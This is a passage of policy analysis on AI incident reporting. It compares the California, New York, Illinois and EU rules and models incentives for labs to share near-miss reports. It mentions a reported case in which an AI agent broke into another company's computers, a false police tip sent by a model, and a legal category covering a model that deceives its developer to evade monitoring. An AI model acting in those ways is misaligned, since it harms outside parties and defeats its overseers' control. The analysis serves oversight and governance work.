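Three US states have passed laws that require labs to report certain incidents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. The table compares the reporting rules. It relies on summaries by IRMI, an insurance publisher, for New York and by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, for the European code.

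| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Correction | Amended report allowed | Amended report allowed | Amended report allowed | Updates every four weeks, then a final report |
| Public records requests | Report exempt | Report exempt | Report exempt | Not covered in the summary |
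| Procedure for withdrawing a report | None | None | None | None in the summary |

A lab that reports an incident and then finds that nothing happened can therefore correct the record in all three states, but the reporting rules do not provide for removing the original report. This matters most in New York and Illinois, where a lab must report within three days of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so some early reports will probably turn out to be wrong.

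The California and Illinois laws let a lab revoke one kind of decision, a declaration that it will comply through a federal reporting system that the state recognizes as equivalent. Revoking the declaration changes the rules the lab must follow from then on but does not retrieve earlier reports. New York has a similar option but requires the lab to send the state copies of its federal reports.

A lab that left the European code would still have to report, too. The code is voluntary, but the reporting duty in the AI Act applies whether or not a lab has signed the code.

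Illinois, New York and California keep the reports from the public, but not from officials who can punish the lab. In Illinois, the lab must send its report to the attorney general, who can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's reporting office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general. California's attorney general may pass reports to other state agencies or the federal government. The California law exempts a report from public records requests, but does not bar its use as evidence against the lab.

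In California, a lab must keep for five years anything it redacts from the safety documents it has to publish. Illinois has the same rule, and so does New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These rules protect the unredacted text of published documents but not the logs behind an incident report. The European code goes further and requires signatories to keep all documentation related to a serious incident for at least five years.

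The records a state keeps permanently may also be brief. On California's reporting form, a lab gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it, and says whether it involved the lab's internal use of a model. A lab could provide all four without explaining which safeguard failed.

The law also partly covers evaluation results. Before releasing a new model, a large lab in California must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The law sets no minimum time for keeping the summary online, so it is unclear when a lab could take it down. The lab must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

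### An intrusion below the threshold

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. The law's definition suggests why. A "critical safety incident" must be one of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
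- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

An agent that breaks into another company's computers may be out of control, but if it injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, the first three categories don't apply. The fourth doesn't require an injury, so it covers near misses, but only those in which the model deceived its own developer.

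Illinois uses the same four categories. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* compares the three state laws and gives a single definition for all three, so a similar intrusion would probably fall below New York's threshold too.

OpenAI notified European authorities of the incident, but the European rules do not require an outside investigation or require labs to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A regulator may therefore know about an incident while other labs remain exposed to the same failure.

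The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 has a much lower threshold, since it counts a control incident even if nobody outside the lab is affected. The working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) is broader still and includes near misses. Labs in the United States are therefore required to report a narrower range of incidents than the voluntary guidance covers.

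Deadlines that run from discovery leave another gap, because a lab that searches its logs less often finds fewer incidents that it has to report. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Even if the tip had been a reportable incident, none of the three states' deadlines would have started until Anthropic discovered it.

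### The voluntary federal arrangements

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented it as showing a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies promised controls to monitor their models, staff with enough authority to prevent hacking, outside evaluation, and review by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

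In December, the six companies set deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists SpaceX among them in place of xAI. Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

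An auditor inside a lab could see near misses that neither regulators nor competitors know about, and might notice if a record had disappeared. Whether the new auditors will do so depends on what access they get and whom they may tell. Illinois law settles some of this. From 2028, large labs there must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The state receives a redacted report, and the lab must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. But the audit checks compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency, so it may not cover every near miss.

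The incident process is less settled than the audits. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that the task force had told labs to report incidents and had put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way to do so. According to Hoefer, the task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, as well as models that cross boundaries on their own. Labs already share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, so the same material could go to both the Forum and the task force. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both groups.

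Labs also have reason to wonder who will read their reports. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force while the FTC is investigating two of the companies the task force wants to hear from. There is no public evidence that the task force has passed reports to the FTC, but a lab cannot rule that out without a written limit on how the government may use the reports. A right to withdraw would be a poor substitute for that limit.

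### A required minimum with voluntary data above it

A pool could combine required reports, which labs cannot withdraw, with voluntary ones, which they can. The required reports would remain even if every lab withdrew everything else. But requiring some reports could also make labs less willing to contribute others voluntarily.

*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyzes a similar problem. Suppose people give voluntarily to a public good, and the government then taxes them and spends the money on the same good. If nobody pays more in tax than they would have given, everyone can reduce their gift by the amount of the tax, and the total stays the same. The total rises if some givers pay more in tax than they would have given. It also rises if people who gave nothing pay part of the tax, because the givers are then better off and spend some of the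 gain on the public good.

The earlier example of members A, B and C shows how this might work with data. Each has 10 units, there is no clean-up cost, and they want totals of 9, 19 and 24. The next table adds a rule that each member must keep a minimum amount in the pool.

| Required from each member | A keeps | B keeps | C keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
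| 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Requiring A to keep 4 units in the pool adds nothing to the total, because B withdraws 4 more. Unlike the givers in Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model, B does not contribute more when it is better off, so making a free rider contribute is not enough to enlarge the pool. The total rises only when the requirement exceeds 4.5 units, which is more than B can offset.

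Even a floor that adds nothing in normal times can help in a crisis. If a lawsuit leads C to withdraw everything it can, the pool falls to 10 units without a floor. With a floor of 4, C has to leave 4 units in the pool, A still leaves 4 and B leaves all 10, so the pool holds 18.

Required reporting can displace voluntary sharing in this way only if the required data serves the same purpose as the voluntary data. The data reported under the state laws mostly does not. Critical incident reports are confidential, and other labs will see only anonymized totals, which California will publish annually from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. A count of serious incidents cannot replace a near-miss report that explains how a safeguard failed, so the state laws give labs little reason to stop sharing near-miss reports.

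A floor could also discourage voluntary sharing by making it riskier. A near-miss report might lead a regulator to ask whether the event should have been reported as an incident, or whether the lab had broken its own published safety framework. In California, either violation can cost a large lab up to $1 million. Lawyers might therefore advise the lab not to share anything close to the reporting threshold. But once a lab has had to report an incident to the state, it has less to lose by telling other labs.

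GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would move the most valuable records into the part of the pool that labs cannot withdraw, but the requirement would be hard to enforce. If California had a 5 percent chance of discovering a concealed near miss, a maximum fine of $1 million would mean an expected fine of at most $50,000. The fine applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a candid report could easily expose such a company to larger claims.

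Labs would take a greater risk in concealing incidents that affect outsiders if victims also reported them. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November meeting at which the task force discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks that use AI. A bank that was attacked could then reveal an incident that a lab had not reported.

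### Preserving records and protecting those who report

GovAI also recommends specifying which data labs must preserve. If a lab had to keep the logs behind every report it shared, other members would still lose access to any report it withdrew, but an investigator could use the logs to reconstruct what happened. Withdrawing a report would also give the lab less legal protection, so it would have less reason to do so.

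The other is to test safe harbors, which protect a company from some or all of the legal consequences of what it reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. A safe harbor addresses the reason for withdrawal while keeping the record in place.

At a White House meeting in November, task force officials recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an account of the meeting by the software company Emergent, officials wanted to limit liability for at least 12 months because existing standards for regulatory action might have a "chilling effect" on sharing. The FTC's chair attended the meeting. Five weeks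 earlier, the task force had warned labs that it would not tolerate delayed notification.

A recommendation to federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or the European Commission. The cautious lab in the earlier example could lose 8 by sharing a record, and it shares only if that possible loss falls below 5. If federal agencies account for 2 of the 8, a federal safe harbor reduces the loss to 6 and the lab still stays out. If they account for 4, the safe harbor reduces the loss to 4 and the lab shares.

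The length of the protection also matters. A safe harbor that covers only cases an agency opens during the 12 months offers almost nothing to a lab that reports in the eleventh month, because the agency could open a case in the thirteenth. Protection that attaches to the report and never expires would be much more useful.

An existing US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, comes closer to this. It protects companies that share information about cyber threats in the ways it prescribes, and restricts regulators' use of that information in enforcement. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) and Constantin noted that the Act was due to expire in December 2026, but under its terms the protections continue to apply to information shared before expiry. Incident reports about AI agents that act on their own may not qualify as cyber threat information, so labs would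 probably need a separate law.

The main objection to safe harbors is that they weaken accountability. In a review of a proposed framework for governing AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the framework's other duties. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also argues that reducing harm from AI requires strong legal liability.

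Reducing liability for labs that report incidents could weaken their incentive to prevent them. Suppose a lab can spend 2 on a safeguard that reduces the chance of an incident from 40 to 20 percent. If an incident would cost the lab 12 in liability, the safeguard saves 2.4 on average, and the lab buys it. If reporting the incident reduces the liability to 8, the safeguard saves only 1.6, and the lab doesn't buy it. A safe harbor that left liability above 10 would preserve the incentive, but it might not be enough to persuade the lab to report.

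A narrower safe harbor could keep the report out of court while leaving the lab liable for anything investigators prove from other evidence. Victims could still sue, and the lab would still have a reason to prevent incidents. Labs might not find this protection reassuring, since a similar gap in protection led some airline pilots to let their reporting programs lapse.

Full protection weakens accountability less if it covers only near misses, because no victim loses a claim. Near-miss records are also the ones regulators are least likely to obtain any other way. But a lab would then have an incentive to describe a harmful incident as a near miss, so someone outside the lab would need to be able to check the logs.

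## Rules that limit or price withdrawal

A safe harbor makes it less risky for members to leave a report in a pool. Members can also adopt their own rules that make withdrawal more expensive, slower or less complete without banning it.

### A minimum that labs may refuse

A state can require every lab to report, but a voluntary pool can only require its members to either leave in a minimum amount of data or withdraw all of it. Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau prove in *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (2015) that even this weaker rule can improve a pool.

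In their model, an analyst estimates an average from figures that people agree to release. Each person first decides how much random noise to add to their figure. A more precise figure improves the estimate for everyone but reveals more about the person. In a safety pool, the closest equivalent to precision is probably how detailed a report is.

Without a minimum, people stop adding precision when the drawbacks of adding a little more outweigh the benefit to themselves, and they ignore the benefit to others. A minimum removes the option of giving slightly less, so they must choose between the minimum and nothing. If the minimum isn't too high, they accept it because giving nothing would damage the estimate too much.

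The next table shows the model's results for six identical labs, with invented costs. Sharing costs a lab 2 × precision², and errors in the estimate cost each lab 60 divided by the six labs' total precision.

| Minimum | Precision per lab | Total if all stay | A lab's loss if it stays | A lab's loss if it alone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 16.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
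| 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 11.5 | 10.9 |

The highest minimum that all six labs will accept is 1, which reduces the variance of the estimate by a quarter. A minimum of 1.1 would make the labs even better off if they all stayed, but each lab would gain by leaving while the others stayed, so one would leave and the total would fall to 5.5.

When labs differ, keeping them all in means setting a minimum that the most reluctant one will accept. If sharing were 50 percent more burdensome for one of the six labs, the minimum could be no higher than about 0.87, for a total of 5.2. The other five could reach a total of 5.7 by setting a minimum of 1.14 and letting the reluctant lab leave. That would be a mistake if the lab was reluctant because it had the most serious failures to report.

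A minimum can also help recruit labs if they see who has joined before deciding how much to share. Without one, a lab in the example does slightly better by staying out (a loss of 14.2 instead of 14.5), because the other five respond by sharing more. Chessa and colleagues show that everyone joins if the minimum is within a certain range, about 0.84 to 1 in this example.

These results are mathematical, and labs might only accept a lower minimum than the model predicts, because a lab that leaves keeps its own records and so loses less than a person in the model does. A minimum also limits how many records a lab can remove, but not which ones. A lab with 30 reports and a minimum of 20 could delete the ten most damaging.

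### Paying labs to leave data in

Han and colleagues consider a company that pays users not to delete their data from its model. The company announces a low price per unit, and each user decides how much data to leave in at that price. The company then raises the price step by step until additional data would cost more than it is worth. It never needs to know how much each user values privacy.

They simulated ten users with equal amounts of data. Averaged over 5,000 runs, the scheme produced a total welfare of 1,977, compared with 1,968 for a scheme that set personal prices using full information about every user's preferences. The scheme with full information should never do worse, so the two were probably about equal and the small difference is presumably a sampling or calculation error.

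That result, which the paper summarizes as at least 99 percent of the informed scheme's welfare, holds when users offer less data than the company wants. Even with welfare that high, the company obtained only about two thirds of the data it wanted. When users offered more than the company wanted, the scheme achieved 61 percent of the informed scheme's welfare, because the company could not tell which users would mind sharing least.

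The simulated users also sell as soon as the price makes it worthwhile, without trying to influence it. Six labs would probably wait for a better price. Suppose leaving its records in the pool costs each lab 2, and each lab's records are worth 10 to the pool. If the pool needs all six labs, a lab loses nothing by waiting, and each can hold out for almost 10. The pool then pays nearly 60 for records it could have kept for little more than 12. If the pool needs only five labs, a lab that waits risks the other five selling first, which keeps the price close to 2. Near-miss reports are hard to replace, so the labs would often be able to hold out for the higher price.

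If labs hold out for a higher price, the pool pays more but can still get the data, unless the labs overestimate what it can pay and keep waiting. Han and colleagues argue that sellers who conspire to withhold data hurt themselves, since they all use the resulting model. This would deter a lab that depends on the pool more than it would deter a lab with its own large testing team.

*Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* proposes a payment tailored to each user who asks to leave. Ding and colleagues set it at:

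*payment = privacy cost + clean-up cost − original reward*

The original reward is subtracted from the payment for staying because a user who leaves has to return it. If a lab received 5 for its data and now faces a legal cost of 7 and a clean-up cost of 1, a payment of 3 makes staying just as good as leaving. A user therefore gains nothing by pretending to want to leave. But the company has to know each user's costs. If a pool paid 3 to any lab that threatened to leave, all the labs would soon threaten to leave.

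The company in this model keeps only the users who are worth the payment. In simulations, it saved up to 11.59 percent compared with offering no payments, and about 54 percent compared with adding them as an afterthought. Adding payments as an afterthought could therefore cost far more than offering none. The savings came at the users' expense. Only 0.28 percent of the simulated users wanted to leave in the main setting, whereas one lab leaving a pool of six would take away 17 percent of the membership.

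A payment could be particularly useful for stopping a chain of withdrawals. In the earlier example of three identical members, a lawsuit drives one out, and the clean-up work then drives out the other two. Paying each of them about 0.33 would keep them in, if each expected the other to stay. The departing member would gain 0.98 from their staying, so it could pay both of them that amount. A member that expected the other to leave would need about 0.59.

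Paying labs to keep reports in the pool works less well for the reports they most want to remove. If the pool pays 1 per report, a lab will keep a report in the pool when its expected legal cost is 0.4, but remove it if a lawsuit raises that cost to 10. The pool could offer more for damaging reports, but a lab that accepted the higher payment would reveal which of its reports were damaging.

### Promises that depend on what others do

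Members could instead promise to leave their data in for a set period. Chen and Komorita (1994), in *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, compared several kinds of pledge with no pledge. Pledges increased cooperation, but the effect depended on how much commitment they required. According to Kurzban and colleagues, contributions were 73 percent of participants' endowments when a pledge bound the whole group to the same amount, and 36 percent when it bound just the person who made it.

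In the jailbreak example, a lab that promises on its own to share a report loses 3, but if the promise binds all three labs, each gains 1. The others can't exploit a generous member, because its pledge binds them too.

A lab whose cost was 5 instead of 3 would lose 1 under the group pledge, so it would refuse to sign. The others could lower the pledge until that lab accepted, or go ahead without it. The pledge must also be enforced. The experimenters could hold participants to their word, but labs would need a contract with penalties large enough to matter to a company facing a lawsuit.

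Matching is more flexible because members need not contribute equal amounts. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, analyze two countries that can promise to add to the public good in proportion to what the other gives. If both can commit, the outcome is efficient. Each country's contribution attracts one from the other, so each gets more of the public good for what it gives.

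The next table applies their formulas to two labs. Each has 12 units of staff time to divide between its own work and a shared pool. A lab's score is the size of the pool multiplied by the time the lab keeps for its own work.

| Arrangement | A gives | B gives | Pool | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Both promise to match | 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
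| Only A promises to match | 3 | 6 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| A offers a fixed amount if B gives enough; otherwise no promises | 5.3 | 6.7 | 12 | 80 | 64 |
| The same offer, but A gives nothing if B refuses | 3 | 9 | 12 | 108 | 36 |

When only A can commit, it sets its matching rate just high enough that it no longer has to give anything directly. The pool grows, but B is worse off than with no promises. A fixed conditional offer makes the pool as large as it should be, but A takes all the gain and may leave B worse off than before. A dominant lab could use such an offer to shift most of the work to a smaller one.

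The efficient result extends to any number of contributors if all of them can commit. But labs can't honestly produce more near misses the way they can always find more staff time, so they would probably have to match one another in something they control, such as the number of tests they run or the years for which they leave existing reports in the pool. Matching could also spread withdrawals. If lab B promises to keep one report in the pool for each of lab A's, then each report A deletes allows B to withdraw one too.

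Under pledge-and-review, members announce what they intend to give, review one another's pledges, and then decide whether to go ahead. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested this with 310 participants in pairs that changed every round. Each participant could contribute up to 12 units, and every unit paid 0.75 to each partner. When there was a review, the contributions took effect only if both partners voted for them. Otherwise each partner received a fallback payment of 12, or in two versions either 6 or 18 at random.

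| | Average contribution | Pairs that rejected the pledges |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 2.6 | |
| Review, fallback of 12 | 5.5 | 30% |
| Review, random fallback known before pledging | 3.5 | 47% |
| Review, random fallback revealed after pledging | 3.3 | 54% |

These averages count a rejected pledge as zero. Payoffs were about 10 percent higher with a review in all three versions, although only the fixed fallback clearly raised contributions. That improvement lasted all 20 rounds. Theory had predicted the largest gain when participants pledged without knowing their fallback. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that a review works because people willing to cooperate can test their partner without risk.

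Before sharing any sensitive records, labs could use the same procedure to agree on how long their reports must stay in the pool. Unanimity would be much harder with six members, though. If six labs voted independently and were as willing to accept as the participants with a fixed fallback, all six would agree about 34 percent of the time, or about 10 percent at the acceptance rate in the last row. After a rejection, the labs could vote again or let those that accepted go ahead without the rest.

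### Limits on when and what a lab can remove

The case for limiting the time and scope of withdrawal is mostly inferred from the models, with some support from neighboring fields. One possible rule would let a lab withdraw a report for a fixed period, after which the report would become permanent. The closest tests are experiments in which people could not take contributions back, which often resulted in larger funds. None of these experiments let people withdraw a contribution for a limited time before it became permanent.

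A short window would let a lab correct a mistake, but would give little protection to a lab that fears a lawsuit. The cautious lab in the earlier example joins only if the right to withdraw avoids more than 37.5 percent of its expected loss. If trouble is equally likely to arise at any time in the five years after the lab shares a report, and deletion always works, the window has to last almost two years for that lab to join. A window of 90 days would avoid only 5 percent of the loss. Labs might also delete anything doubtful just before the deadline, as some of Kurzban's students took their tokens out in the last few seconds.

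The pool could instead require notice, for example 90 days between a request and the deletion. Other members would have time to learn from the report or persuade the lab to stay, and a lab whose lawsuit ended early could cancel its request. Treaties commonly require notice of exit, which differs from notice of deletion. But notice could start a rush to leave. In Gaudeul and colleagues' partnership experiment, people left because they feared that their partner would, and a public request to withdraw would give labs a better reason for that fear. A notice period would also make the right less useful to a cautious lab, since a court might demand the report before the 90 days were up.

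Another rule would let a lab remove its name from its reports but not the content. The first lab to use it would gain almost no protection, because if the other five keep their names on their reports, everyone knows who wrote the unnamed ones. Removing every name from the start avoids this problem, and NASA's aviation reporting system shows that this can work with many contributors. A trusted third party could keep the names and pass on questions, so engineers could still ask what happened.

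The members could also cut off a lab that deletes its data. In the example of A, B and C, suppose a member that removes any data loses the use of the pool. A then gets 2.43 by keeping all 10 of its units in the pool and 0 by withdrawing, so it stays. B and C do the same, and the pool holds 30 units instead of 19. But the threat works only on labs that need the pool. If A's independence index rose from 1 to more than about 17, A would withdraw anyway.

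A lab that loses access for deleting a report misses only future reports. Losing all access might be too harsh a penalty for deleting a single report, because the lab would then have no reason to leave its other reports in. A temporary or partial loss would work more like the moderate penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause.

Finally, the pool could publish a notice whenever a lab removes a record, giving the date and the type of record. Newcomers would know something was missing. Disclosure theory suggests that their suspicion might discourage labs from removing records of failures, unless innocent withdrawals were common.

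A better notice would also include the withdrawn test's result, so that anyone could calculate the true failure rate. But any notice might help a plaintiff, who would learn that a record had existed and could ask the lab for its copy.

The table assesses each rule against four problems. A right to withdraw can cause three of them and relieve the fourth, refusal to join. The entries on withdrawal by labs are inferences, and the last column gives the evidence behind them.

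| Rule | Free riding | Cascades | Selective removal | Refusal to join | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum contribution | Less, up to a limit | May turn partial withdrawal into full withdrawal | Little effect above the minimum | More if the minimum is too high | Proof and simulations |
| Payment to keep data | Less | Can stop them | Keeps harmless records more easily than damaging ones | Less | Simulations |
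| Pledge that binds the group | Much less among those who sign | Fewer while it lasts | Less only if it covers every record | More among reluctant labs | Experiments |
| Matching | Less, especially if all can commit | Possibly more | Little effect | More if one lab can dictate terms | Theory |
| Pledge-and-review | Less | Little effect | Little effect | Less, but unanimity may fail | Experiment with pairs |
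| Lock after a window | Less | Fewer once records lock | Only before the deadline | More among labs that fear late lawsuits | Inference from tests of permanent contributions |
| Notice period | Little effect | Slower, or a rush to leave | Others can learn from the record first | Slightly more | Inference; treaties use notice for exit |
| Removal of names only | Little effect | Fewer, as the content stays | Content stays | Less in a large pool | Used from the start in aviation |
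| Loss of access | Less among dependent labs | Could turn one deletion into exit | Less if the penalty is moderate | Little effect | Inference from the withdrawal game |
| Public notice of removal | Easier to see | Could cause alarm | Easier to see, and less harmful if the result stays | Slightly more | Inference from disclosure theory |
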